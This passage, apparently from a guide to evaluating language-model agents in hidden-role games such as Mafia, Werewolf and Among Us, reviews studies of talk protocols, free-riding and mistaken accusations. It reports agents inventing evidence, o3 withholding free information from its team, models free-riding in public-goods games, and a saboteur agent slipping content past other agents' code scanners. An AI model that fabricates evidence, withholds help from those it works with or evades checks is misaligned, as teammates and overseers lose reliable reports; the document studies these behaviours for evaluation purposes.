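Broadcast groups had a higher tilt than silent groups in all nine combinations of group size and mafia size tested, from 8 to 46 players. The difference ranged from 0.35 to 1.05. With 5 mafia members among 46 players, the difference was 0.62, and the town won 70% of broadcast games and 29% of silent ones.

Silent groups never did better than chance, and in six of the nine combinations they did worse. With 5 mafia members among 16 players, the silent town won less than 3% of its games. Huang and Xiao suggest that the mafia used the published voting record to coordinate their own votes and chose their night victims to protect themselves. They did not run experiments to test these explanations.

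Turn-taking lost most of the advantage of talk. It had a lower tilt than broadcast in seven of the nine combinations and a higher tilt than silence in only three. In 16-player games with random elimination, each side would win half the time if there were 2.6 mafia members. This number rises to 3.7 with broadcast, but is only 2.2 with turn-taking and 2.4 with silence.

Huang and Xiao call a day a landslide if at least 75% of the votes go to one player. In the voting records, turn-taking groups agreed on a target as often as broadcast groups did, but chose worse targets.

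| | Broadcast | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days with a landslide | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Mafia hits in landslides, relative to chance | 2.53 times | 1.08 times |
| Mafia hits on other days, relative to chance | 1.06 times | 0.82 times |
| Probability that a vote goes to the day's most accused player | 47% | 48% |

An evaluator who measured only how often players agreed would have missed the difference between the two protocols. A landslide vote was strong evidence against its target under broadcast but almost no evidence under turn-taking. Landslides account for about two fifths of the difference in accuracy between the protocols, and days without a landslide account for the rest.

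The difference is probably due to players writing their statements independently. If several players accuse the same person without having read each other's statements, they have each made a separate judgement, whereas players who speak in turn can repeat an earlier claim without any evidence of their own. Taking turns also weakens the procedure for choosing a random player by adding up numbers, because the last player to name a number can steer the result.

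Agreement in speech was also a poor guide to how players voted. On days that opened with an accusation, later speakers named the accused more often in turn-taking games than in broadcast games (0.84 against 0.62), but votes followed the accusation less often (0.34 against 0.43). An evaluator who counts repeated accusations as coordination would overestimate it in turn-taking games.

Counting only citizens' votes gives the same pattern as the tilt. Citizens voted for mafia members more often than chance in all nine broadcast combinations and about as often as chance in silence. With turn-taking, they did so less often than chance, clearly in four of the nine combinations.

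The variant with a detective tested whether a group could use one member's private knowledge. In games with 4 mafia members among 26 players, one citizen learned a player's true role every night. The town won 65% of these games and 61% of matched games without a detective, a difference that could easily be chance. Huang and Xiao calculated that the town would have won 77% if everyone could have trusted the detective. The 12-point gap is an estimate of what the town loses when an informed ally can't prove who they are. Part of it probably reflects the danger of speaking up, since the mafia usually killed a detective who had revealed their role.

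### Limited talk in larger groups

With 70 players, the full discussion no longer fits into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so Huang and Xiao gave each player a separate random sample of the day's statements. They ran 40 games in each condition.

| Statements read per day | Tilt (95% interval) | Town wins in 40 games |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.07 (−0.25 to 0.12) | 16 |
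| 8 | −0.54 (−0.81 to −0.30) | 10 |
| 12 | −0.37 (−0.62 to −0.15) | 18 |

Groups whose members read eight statements a day were clearly worse at finding the mafia than silent groups. For groups whose members read 12, the difference was −0.30, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.01, so it may be due to chance.

The groups that read 12 statements won slightly more often than the silent ones despite their lower tilt. They made most of their mistakes early, with a tilt of −1.27 in the first ten days and about zero from day 21 on. Early mistakes do less harm because the mafia can win only near the end of a game. A single tilt for the whole game does not show this, so evaluators should also report separate early and late tilts.

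In groups of 46, reading 8 or 12 statements a day appeared to help compared with silence, by 0.23 and 0.39 respectively, though neither gain is certain. Reading every statement helped by 0.80. Across all available games, the effect of limited reading was about 0.7 lower with 70 players than with 46, and the intervals for this difference exclude zero at both reading limits. When Huang and Xiao compared equal numbers of games at the two sizes, the difference remained clear for 8 statements but not for 12.

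Limited reading also means that players share less evidence. If two players each read 8 statements chosen at random, they share about 0.9 statements on average in a group of 70 and 1.4 in a group of 46. This may help explain why talk did so little for coordination, but not why coordination was worse with talk than without it. An evaluator could test the effect of shared evidence by giving all players the same eight statements.

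Full discussion at 70 players was never tested, so large groups may still benefit from open discussion. In a group of 100, one player who read 20 statements a day ran out of context by day 38. Summaries or a longer context window might raise the limit.

### Notes passed from game to game

After each game, every agent saw the true roles and rewrote its private strategy notes for the next game. Most conditions ran for 40 or 60 games, with new roles each time. To test the notes themselves, Huang and Xiao ran 40 new games, with 3 mafia members among 16 players, using the notes written after 60 games. They then ran the same 40 role assignments with blank notes.

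With broadcast talk, the groups with blank notes had a tilt of 1.36, and the town won 31 of the 40 games. Notes from earlier broadcast games lowered the tilt by 1.37, to about chance, and notes from silent games lowered it by 1.25. The drop was clear for five of the six independent sets of notes.

This is partly because players without notes often announced that they were citizens, which mafia members did less often, and inherited notes discouraged these announcements. But the announcements mattered most as a clue on the first day, and the notes also lowered the tilt on later days.

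The advantage of broadcast over silence did not depend on the notes. In the first games, before any agent had written notes, the difference in tilt was 1.25 across 23 matched role assignments. An evaluator whose agents remember earlier games, as in Ellawela's Avalon series, should therefore include a condition without memory, because a low score could otherwise reflect the lessons the agents wrote for themselves.

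Another test shows that results from one set of notes can easily mislead. In the first family of agents, notes written in broadcast games worked better in silent games, and notes written in silent games worked better in broadcast games. Huang and Xiao repeated the test with two more families. One showed a weak effect in the same direction, the other showed the opposite effect, and the combined effect was close to zero.

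### How far the Mafia results apply

The 7,416 games are strong evidence that broadcast talk helped Claude Haiku 4.5 in this version of Mafia. They are much weaker evidence about other models, because nearly every player was a copy of Haiku. In the only test with another model, Claude Sonnet 5 played the mafia against a Haiku town for 30 games. The town's win rate fell by 22 percentage points (interval 2 to 42). The town's tilt was still 0.43, but its interval just included zero.

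The advantage of broadcast may depend on habits specific to Haiku. Citizens who announced their role in the first games gave the group a clue that another model might not provide. An evaluator could compare broadcast and turn-taking again with other models, and with a different model in each seat.

A technical fault also deleted parts of some agents' memories in 549 games, or 12% of the games in which agents built up notes. When Huang and Xiao left these games out, broadcast still beat silence in all nine combinations, but two of their secondary results were no longer clear.

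### Separate scores for agreement and accuracy

Groups can agree on the wrong target just as often as on the right one, so an evaluator needs separate scores for agreement and accuracy. In the earlier example of a seven-player Werewolf game, good players A, B, C and D and werewolves X and Y are still alive on the first day.

| Votes of the good players | Pairs that agree | Votes for a werewolf |
|---|---|---|
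| All four vote for X | 100% | 100% |
| A and B vote for X, C and D for Y | 33% | 100% |
| A, B and C vote for D, and D votes for X | 50% | 25% |
| Random votes, on average | 16% | 40% |

The second row is the split vote from the earlier example, a failure that a score for accuracy alone would miss. In the third row, a score for agreement alone would be higher than in the second, even though the players are about to eliminate an ally.

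The evaluator should compare both scores with the current chance rate, as in the last row. The evaluator should also calculate both from private votes taken before the discussion. If accuracy was already high and only agreement rises, the players have used the discussion to settle on one of the suspects. If agreement rises while accuracy stays at the chance rate, they have followed each other without learning who the adversaries are.

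## Free-riding

An agent that doesn't contribute to its team is free-riding if it could have contributed, doing so would have had a downside for it, and it shares in the team's win either way. An evaluator has to establish all three conditions, because a silent player may have nothing useful to say or may have good reason to wait. Even the self-centred advice that the Clocktower players wrote to themselves doesn't show free-riding, because helping an ally may have had no downside for them.

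### Why ordinary rules hide it

Under ordinary rules, players who die still win with their team. Suppose a team win is worth 100 points to an agent and its own survival is worth another *s* points. Speaking up raises the team's chance of winning by *g* and the agent's own risk of dying by *d*. An agent that cares only about its own points should speak when

100 × *g* > *s* × *d*.

Ordinary rules set *s* to zero, so even a completely selfish agent should speak whenever this helps the team. It would make the same choices as a loyal agent, and nobody could distinguish the two from a log. An agent that stays silent under these rules may have nothing to add, may believe that secrecy helps the team, or may be trying to survive although the rules give it no reason to.

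Speaking up is dangerous. In the broadcast games that Huang and Xiao analysed, the mafia killed citizens who had announced their role 37% more often than expected by chance. Detectives who announced themselves died the following night in 40 of 46 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. Citizens who had voted to eliminate a mafia member also died more often, especially in silent games. These are associations, so the mafia may have chosen some victims for other reasons.

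The danger of speaking affects the team differently depending on the speaker's role. A dead detective can make no more reports, so a detective who stays hidden may be protecting the team. But the mafia in this game kills a citizen every night, so when an ordinary citizen draws the attack, another citizen survives and the speaker bears most of the harm. An ordinary citizen's silence is therefore more suspicious than a detective's.

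Citizens in these games mostly stopped announcing their role, which looks like free-riding. In the first broadcast games, citizens announced their role in 91% of their opening statements, compared with 30% for the mafia. This helped the town, whose first vote hit a mafia member in 13 of 23 games, against 4.3 expected by chance. By the second and third games, only 21% of citizens made the announcement, and the town lost most of this advantage.

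The citizens had stopped giving a signal that helped the team but put the sender at risk. Self-protection is one possible reason, but citizens whose notes said nothing about announcements also mostly stopped making them, and few groups wrote down early on that announcing was dangerous.

### Counting new evidence

The simplest measure of contribution is the amount of new evidence in each message. A human or model judge counts the observations, contradictions and arguments in the message that nobody has mentioned before.

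This count can be too high or too low. An agent that invents sightings scores well, so the evaluator should check factual claims against the game log and count only the true ones. Useful messages can also score zero. In Foaster's game, Bob's commitment to vote against Nina contained no new evidence, yet his allies became much more willing to eliminate her. A player who confirms an ally's alibi may also score zero for repeating the ally's words, even though the alibi now has a second witness.

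The count also depends on what the player could have learned. A villager who has seen nothing may have no evidence to offer, while a seer gets a new result every morning. Evaluators should compare players with the same role and similar information.

### Replaying the game without a message

An evaluator can measure a message's effect by replaying the game from a saved point with the message removed. If allies cast 55% of their votes for adversaries with the message and 50% without it, the message raised that share by 5 percentage points.

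Language models can respond differently to identical prompts, so both figures have to come from replays. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, the experimenters saved 30 Werewolf games at the start of each day and replayed the days with one speaker's messages reworded. In control replays with nothing altered, 14.2% of the other players' votes still differed from the original game.

So if 16% of votes change after a deletion, the deletion itself may account for only about two percentage points. The evaluator should also compare voting accuracy with and without the message, because a changed vote may be no worse than the original. By the formula used earlier for win rates, detecting a difference between 55% and 50% takes about 1,560 independent votes in each condition. Votes from the same game are not independent, so the real number is higher. The evaluator can rarely score a single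 message this precisely, so they should average over many messages by the same agent.

There are two ways to run the replay. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) deletes messages from the context of the agent making a decision and resamples only that decision. This takes little compute, but other players' replies to the deleted message stay in the transcript and may reveal its content. The Werewolf experimenters instead regenerated everything from the first altered speech onward. That captures indirect effects, such as an ally repeating the point to someone else, but adds noise. In either design, the remaining players may treat a missing statement as suspicious silence. Replacing the message with a neutral sentence such as "I have nothing to add" reduces this problem, although some players may find that suspicious too.

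Replay can also give too little credit when allies say the same thing. Suppose A and B both report seeing player 4 beside the body. Allies vote correctly 55% of the time if they hear at least one report and 45% if they hear neither. Deleting either report alone changes nothing, so each player appears to have contributed nothing. Deleting both lowers the rate of correct votes by 10 percentage points. The Shapley value, which averages a player's contribution over every order in which the players could be added, credits each of them with 5 points.

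*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment* uses a similar check for redundancy. If messages are redundant, removing the whole group should cause a large drop, but removing only the strongest message should cause a limited one.

A wrong message can still help. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) measures whether a message's own answer is correct separately from how the message affects the agent that receives it. In a hidden-role game, a mistaken accusation might provoke a reply that exposes an adversary. Replay would credit the accuser for the exposure, even though the accuser neither knew about it nor intended it.

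An evaluator can ask a model to read the log and judge what would have happened without a player, instead of replaying the game. *Agents that Matter* (2026) includes a prompt like this, which asks whether a task would still succeed if a judge ignored certain agents. According to *Wrong but Useful*, such judgements did not match the results of removing the agents.

### Taking risks for the team

The third measure is how often an agent accepts a personal risk to help its team, for example by revealing that it is the seer when it has found a werewolf. This measure comes closest to the definition because helping the team puts the agent at risk. The evaluator counts only the occasions when the agent had useful information to disclose, and reports the share in which the agent disclosed it.

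A low share may reflect good strategy. A seer may reasonably wait when no one can protect them and one more night could reveal a second werewolf. Waiting makes less sense under rules like the standard ones in *Game Arena*, where the doctor could protect the seer every night. Prompts that advise players to hide their role also lower the share. A high share isn't always good either, because an agent that announces its role in every game may not have noticed the danger.

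The evaluator can test whether disclosure would have helped by replaying the same morning with a short public statement of the seer's true result added. If the village does no better, the seer's silence didn't hurt the team.

### Copied statements

Copying looks like a sign of free-riding, since a player who repeats an accusation appears to take part without doing any work. In AmongUs-X, Mirakhor classed 24.9% of crewmates' meeting statements as "parroting" when the speech validator was off, and 8.4% when it was on. For impostors, the figures were 2.7% and 0%.

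The drop among crewmates is a reason to doubt that free-riding caused the copying. The validator checks statements and has the model rewrite those it rejects, but it doesn't change what players gain from winning or surviving. Mirakhor blames much of the problem on the original simulator, which gave agents almost the same prompt in every round of discussion. An agent that receives the same request three times may well give the same answer. AmongUs-X therefore divides meetings into stages and assigns speakers different functions and styles.

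Impostors may have copied less because they had more to say. Each has a prepared cover story, while a crewmate who has spent the game alone in one room has little to report after the first round.

Agents can also repeat each other because they reason alike. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes its name from the finding that people in larger groups each produce less. It estimates a correlation of 0.56 to 0.85 between agents in a debate, compared with 0.02 to 0.35 in three sets of data on human groups. A group of *n* members with correlation *ρ* provides about as much independent information as

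*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

separate members. Five agents with these correlations are worth only 1.1 to 1.5 independent ones, and five people 2.1 to 4.6. The study explicitly does not claim that the agents are loafing. Five copies of one model could each work hard on the same evidence and still produce five versions of one argument.

Speaking order matters too. In Huang and Xiao's turn-taking games, a citizen's chance of announcing their role rose from 0.5% to 41% once someone else had announced theirs. If announcements are as dangerous there as in broadcast games, the citizens who copied them were taking a risk, which is the opposite of free-riding. To test whether agents copy to save effort, an evaluator should first have them write their statements at the same time.

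### Free-riding in public-goods games

Economists study free-riding with public-goods games, in which a player who contributes takes a fixed, visible loss. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members. If all seven share one pool, each token contributed earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.23 to the contributor, so an agent always earns more by keeping everything.

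Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups with separate pools. Members could pay to reward or punish each other in only one of the groups. A contribution of five tokens or fewer counted as free-riding.

| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
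| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. However, the figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run, while those for the other models are averages of five runs. The prompt also described the game without giving the agents a goal, so an agent that maximised its own tokens did not violate any instruction.

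A broader study, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), did not find the same pattern. It tested 41 open-weight models in six economic games, usually with two groups of five players. Reasoning versions were not clearly more selfish, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference in either direction. In the public-goods game, only 2.4% of play came close to the best result for the group. The rest was not all free-riding, since an agent that contributes half its tokens also falls well short of that result.

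Kumar and colleagues also had the models work in teams on scientific reports. After adjusting for general ability and for play in the other games, they found that models which gave more to their group in the public-goods game wrote reports with higher quality scores but lower accuracy and completeness. How much a model contributes in the game is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its useful work directly.

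These results show that some models will take advantage of a group when the rules reward them for it, but they carry over only partly to hidden-role games. In a public-goods game, every member wants the pool to grow, and agents can see what others contributed, even when the program hides their names. In Mafia, an innocent player shares information with people who may use it against the team, and can't safely punish a silent player, who may be an ally with nothing to report. Agents might contribute less under these conditions because they fear helping an enemy, which would be distrust rather than free-riding. An evaluator could test this by rewarding two of the seven players for making the pool fail, and comparing games in which the others know who the two are with games in which they don't.

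### Withholding help that costs nothing

Agents sometimes withhold information even when they have nothing to gain by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the other copies. Sending information was free, the sender kept a copy, and the instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 still completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple cooperative program, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many.

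To separate unwillingness from inability, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the ideal result, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When the program made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer, the result was only 15% of the ideal. The researchers conclude that o3 and two other models withheld information. The conclusion is less secure for one of these, o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in ordinary games but reached only 17% of the ideal result when the program made the requests. The automatic requests may themselves have lowered its score.

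The agents lost nothing by helping, so this withholding is not free-riding in the strict sense. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a silent seer is avoiding a loss. A small bonus for each truthful message increased sharing among the models that had withheld information, which suggests that evaluators can use private rewards to learn why an agent holds back.

### Changing the reward for survival

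The most direct test of free-riding is to vary how much an agent gains by staying alive. In the design proposed here, the evaluator starts from saved games in which the seer has just found a werewolf. The evaluator tells the seer that a team win is worth 100 points whether or not the seer survives, and that surviving earns an extra 0, 10 or 50 points, depending on the condition. Everything else stays the same, including the other players' prompts.

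Suppose replays show that disclosure raises the village's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and the seer's risk of dying by 20. If a win is worth 100 points, the seer gains an average of 5 points from the team's result. With a survival bonus of 10 points, the seer loses an average of 2 points from the added risk of dying, so disclosure is still worthwhile. With a bonus of 50, the average loss is 10 points, and a selfish seer should stay silent. The break-even bonus is 25 points.

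If seers disclose less often as the survival bonus grows, they are giving up some of the team's chance of winning for a private reward. To detect a fall in the disclosure rate from 60% to 40%, the evaluator needs about 95 independent games per condition. The zero-point condition should use the same sentence about survival as the others, because the mention itself could make an agent more cautious. The prompt should name the team's win as the goal, since an agent told to maximise its own points would only be following instructions by staying silent.

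When a prompt already tells players to stay alive, the evaluator can run the test in reverse by removing that instruction and explaining that dead players share fully in the win. If the agent then contributes more, its earlier silence was at least partly self-protection.

An agent that says little whatever the bonus needs a different test. The evaluator can privately ask a copy of the agent for the most useful evidence it could give its allies. If the copy has none, the agent was unable to contribute. If the copy gives good evidence that the agent never shared, the agent may have judged that silence was better for the team. The evaluator can check that judgment by replaying the game with the evidence made public.

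## Mistaken accusation

An agent that speaks up can hurt its own side by accusing an ally. This counts as a mistake even if the accusation looked sensible at the time. Accusing good players is ordinary play for adversaries, so evaluators should leave adversaries' accusations out of the count.

A wrong belief about an ally does more harm the further the agent acts on it. A private suspicion may only stop the agent from confiding in the ally. A public accusation makes other players suspicious too, and if the ally is the seer, it may force them to reveal their role to avoid elimination. A vote brings the ally closer to elimination but is rarely enough on its own. Elimination removes the ally's vote and knowledge, and on the first day of seven-player Werewolf it normally loses the game for their team. Evaluators should record suspicion, accusation, vote and elimination separately, because an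 agent may accuse an ally to see how they react and then vote for someone else.

They also need a rule for what counts as an accusation. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, distinguish soft suspicion (suggesting that a player may be a werewolf) from direct accusation (stating that the player is one). Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the messages from 200 games, and its labels matched those of human readers in 144 of the 150 cases checked.

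### Error rates and chance

The simplest measure is the share of an agent's accusations that fall on allies. In a seven-player game, a good player has four allies and two adversaries, so random accusations would fall on an ally 67% of the time. An agent that is wrong in half of its accusations therefore does better than chance. After one ally has died, the chance rate is 60%, so the evaluator should recalculate it for each accusation.

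An agent that never accuses anyone gets a perfect score on this measure but exposes no adversaries. In the worked example for the Brier score, the player gave the four allies suspicions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and the two adversaries 0.5 and 0.3. The table shows the trade-off if the player accuses everyone whose suspicion reaches a given level.

| Accuse at or above | Accusations | Mistaken | Adversaries missed |
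|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The same beliefs produce error rates from 33% to 100%, depending only on how readily the player accuses. Evaluators should therefore report missed adversaries alongside mistaken accusations and compare models at a similar number of accusations per game.

The rules determine how cautious a village should be. On the first day of the seven-player game, four good players and two werewolves are alive. Suppose the seer and guard achieve nothing, later votes are no better than random, and the village can choose to execute nobody.

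- If it executes nobody today, it must hit a werewolf the next day (a 2 in 5 chance) and another later (1 in 3), so it wins 2 games in 15.
- If it executes a werewolf today, it wins 1 game in 3.
- If it executes a good player today, it loses.

An execution is worthwhile only if the village is more than 40% sure that its target is a werewolf. A random choice among the six players would pick a werewolf 33% of the time, so a village without evidence should wait.

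Mirakhor reports a related count for AmongUs-X, "false fires" per game: 0.17 with the structured memory ledger, 0.27 with no memory and 0.33 with free-form memory. The account of this test doesn't define the term, which could refer to accusations, votes or ejections. Accusations seem unlikely, since crewmates who talk for three rounds per meeting would surely accuse an innocent player more than once in six games.

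The figures of 0.17 and 0.27 more plausibly count wrongful ejections per game, but that reading is also hard to reconcile with the debate test. If the skip and success rates in Mirakhor's chart of that test are shares of all meetings, the remaining 22.5% of meetings ejected a crewmate. At that rate, 0.17 wrongful ejections per game would imply fewer than one meeting per game, unless the two tests used very different games. With 100 games per condition, the difference between 0.17 and 0.27 could also easily be chance. Anyone who cites these figures should not call them accusation rates.

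### The saboteur game in the AI Village

One mistaken accusation comes from the AI Village, a project in which agents run by different models share a group chat and each have a computer, internet access and a lasting memory. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes how the project's twelve agents had to develop a turn-based role-playing game together while some secretly sabotaged it.

At the start of each day, every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to slip "easter eggs" into the game without the others noticing. An easter egg was any reference to an egg that a human would recognise. The agents could call only four meetings a day, at which they could vote a suspect out for the rest of the day. They could vote out an innocent agent by mistake.

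Twelve dice produce two saboteurs a day on average, but about 11% of days would have none. An honest agent with no evidence should assume each of the others has a one in six chance of being a saboteur, so a random accusation would be wrong 83% of the time.

On the first day, technical problems made GPT-5 rather quiet, and the other agents became wary of it. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to find an "EGG" pattern in the white space of a script GPT-5 had written. Every other agent went along with this, and the vote was unanimous. GPT-5 was apologetic, although it was never a saboteur.

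The evidence was poor in two ways. The agents rolled for their roles again each day, so GPT-5's silence on the first day was no evidence about its role on the second. And an agent that can choose how to read the spaces in a script can probably find three letters in almost any script. The others could have tested the claim by searching their own scripts in the same way. They could also have asked whether a human would recognise the pattern, as the rules required of an easter egg.

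Agents also mistook clumsy work for sabotage. DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated a dice roll and Gemini 2.5 botched a code review, and Tekofsky notes that such mistakes can look deliberate to more capable agents. Sometimes the blunderer was a saboteur, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its sabotage plan in the group chat. The agents also missed real sabotage when Claude Opus 4.6 used a visual shape to get past the programs they had built to scan new code for egg-related words.

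This was one informal run, so it cannot show how often groups convict an innocent agent on such evidence. The unanimous vote is also weaker evidence of shared error than it seems, because any saboteurs that day had good reason to vote against someone else.

### Causes in the record

To find out why a good player accused an ally, the evaluator can compare the player's stated reason with the game log and with what other players had already said.

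| Cause | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Misread evidence | The event happened, but the accuser drew the wrong conclusion or misunderstood a rule |
| Invented evidence | Nothing in the log matches the claim |
| Silence or incompetence taken as guilt | The accuser's reason is that the target said little, hedged or made mistakes |
| An adversary's framing | An adversary made the case against the target first |
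| Following an earlier accuser | Another good player made the case first, and the accuser added nothing to it |

A player who misreads a rule can condemn an honest player, as Emily could have done by inventing a rule in Clocktower. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, tested how much misread rules and persuasive speech affect models' judgements. They took situations from televised Werewolf games between people and asked models whom they would vote for and which players were on the other side. In one variation they added a short reminder of the rules, and in another they rewrote all the speeches as neutral summaries.

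Neither change made much difference. Averaged over the two questions, the six models' scores changed by less than 1.5 percentage points with the reminder. With neutral summaries, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 rose by about 3 points and those of the other four by one point or less. Even the 3-point gains may be noise, because these two models' vote scores varied by 4 or 5 points between identical runs.

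Invented evidence is easiest to find in games that log every player's movements. In AmongUs-X cross-play, the speech validator rejected and regenerated statements in about 6% to 9% of meeting turns. One of the two main reasons was that small models claimed to have seen things in rooms they had never visited. Crewmates also presented hearsay as their own observation in 2.8% of their statements without the validator and 0.4% with it. This error is rare but can be very damaging because it makes one accusation look like two independent sightings.

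Other honest players besides GPT-5 have attracted suspicion by holding back. In the 100 Werewolf games of *WOLF* (2025), players judged one another's statements for deception. They flagged werewolves 60.1% of the time and villagers about 48% to 50% of the time. *WOLF* attributes part of the suspicion of villagers to honest players who withheld information or hedged. Villagers often labelled such statements of their own as deceptive, so the observers weren't always wrong about the statements, but they were wrong to treat caution as a sign of being a werewolf.

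Framing is a deliberate attempt to produce a mistaken accusation. In AmongUs-X, the program gives each impostor three lies to choose from before a meeting. One of these lies, the "Frame Job", names a crewmate to blame and supplies a motive based on that crewmate's visible movements. The evaluator can therefore check whether a crewmate's accusation repeats a story the program gave to an impostor.

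### How far listeners follow an accuser

Yang and colleagues measured how much one accusation changes a listener's beliefs. They gave 40 open-weight model configurations the history of a Werewolf game as one village player had seen it. Each configuration rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly werewolf). It then read the accusing message along with its earlier ratings and reported how far each rating had shifted. The test used 1,224 messages.

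Direct accusations raised the models' suspicion of the accused more than soft ones did. When the accuser was on the village side, suspicion rose by 0.98 after a direct accusation and by 0.49 after a soft one. When the accuser was a werewolf, it rose by 0.74 and 0.30. The shift also depended on how the listener had rated the accuser beforehand.

| Rise in suspicion of the accused | Accuser trusted | Neutral | Accuser distrusted |
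|---|---|---|---|
| Accuser on the village side | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Accuser a werewolf | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that these models still struggle to combine the content of an accusation with their trust in its source. The table supports this only in part. A listener that trusts a werewolf does not know the accuser is a werewolf, so it has no reason to treat the accusation differently from a trusted villager's. Its mistake was trusting the werewolf. Accusations also influenced the models much less when they distrusted the accuser, so they did take trust into account.

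The models' ratings of the accusers are better evidence of gullibility. On average, the models became less suspicious of a player who had just accused someone, even if that player was a werewolf they already distrusted. Werewolves make accusations too, so an accusation alone is a poor reason to trust the accuser. Models with at least 30 billion parameters did better when the accuser was a werewolf they distrusted. These models' suspicion of the accuser rose by 0.47, and their suspicion of the accused fell slightly, by 0.12.

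The test included no closed models such as GPT or Claude. The tested models were also asked directly for a shift, which may have encouraged them to report one. An evaluator could check this by asking the same question after a message that accuses nobody.

### Who started it

Private beliefs collected before the discussion show which players already suspected the target and which began to only after others had spoken. Suppose A accuses D, B and C repeat the accusation, and all four are good players. Each of A, B and C faces three allies and two adversaries, so the base rate for any other player being an adversary is 0.4. The evaluator has recorded how much A, B and C each suspect D.

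| Player | Before the discussion | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the transcript, B and C both look like followers. The private beliefs show that B suspected D independently and only C changed sides. Asking for beliefs after every message, as Foaster did, would also show which message changed C's mind. From the second day on, a belief recorded before the discussion may already reflect the previous day's talk, so the evaluator should look for when suspicion of D first rose above the base rate.

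C may still have had a good reason to change sides, for example if A reported a real contradiction in D's story. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes a method that could help check this. A program estimates each player's role using only events the agent could see, and records which event caused each change in its estimates. In "shadow mode", the agent never sees these estimates, so they don't affect its play. The estimates are the program's inferences, not the agent's beliefs. If an agent's stated suspicion jumps while the program's estimate doesn't change, the agent may have relied on rhetoric or on something it imagined.

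In the AI Village, private ratings taken just before DeepSeek-V3.2's announcement would have shown whether the other agents were following its lead or had already decided against GPT-5 because of its silence. Both causes can also act together. In recorded Among Us games, *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* found wrong votes that had several redundant supports, and removing the strongest one almost never changed the vote.

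### Mistakes that were reasonable at the time

Even a player who reasons well will sometimes accuse an ally because their information is limited. One way to identify such cases is to ask what a skilled human would have done. Song and colleagues also compared models with the best player on the winning side of each televised game. At selected moments, the model received only the public information available at that point and named the player it would eliminate. *Vote alignment* is the share of cases in which the model chose the same target as the human. *Opponent-role inference* measures how well the model identified the players on the other side, judged by their true roles.

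| Model | Vote alignment | Opponent-role inference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 78% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 62% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 26% | 26% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched the human votes most often, but GPT-5 was best at identifying opponents. An evaluator with both measures can separate two kinds of mistaken accusation. If the model and the skilled human both voted against the same ally, the evidence probably made that ally look guilty. If the human voted against an adversary on the same evidence, the model probably missed something.

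The published scores don't make this separation, because they combine votes against allies with votes against adversaries. An evaluator who wants to use the method would need to change it in several ways:

- The best player on the winning side is sometimes a werewolf, whose votes are meant to mislead. The comparison should include only good players.
- A human seer votes with private knowledge that the model doesn't have. The evaluator should use ordinary villagers or give the model the same knowledge.
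- Winners' votes are more likely to have been right, partly by luck, so reasonable mistakes from lost games never enter the comparison. Several skilled players who don't know the roles could vote on each situation instead. If four in ten choose the same innocent player, a model that does so has not made an unusual mistake.

When human votes are not available, a model that took no part in the game can serve as the reader. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) has one fixed model read transcripts of Mafia games played by people and by language models and name the two mafia members. It counts how often the reader gets at least one right and how often it gets both. In a seven-player game, random guesses would get at least one right 52% of the time and both right 5% of the time, so a rate that looks high on the first measure can be close to chance.

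To judge a mistaken accusation, the evaluator would end the transcript just before it and ask another model to identify an adversary. If that model also picks the innocent player, the record was misleading, but if it picks an adversary, the accuser had better evidence available. The second model should come from a different model family, because a copy of the accuser may repeat its mistake.

Suspecting an ally can be reasonable even when executing them is not. On the first day of the seven-player game, two of the six living players are werewolves, so a reader who has only the public record should give each player, on average, a 33% chance of being a werewolf. If the most suspected player is good but has an estimated chance of 35%, the village should discuss the suspicion but execute nobody, because under the assumptions used earlier an execution is worthwhile only if the village's shared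 estimate is above 40%.

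## False signals

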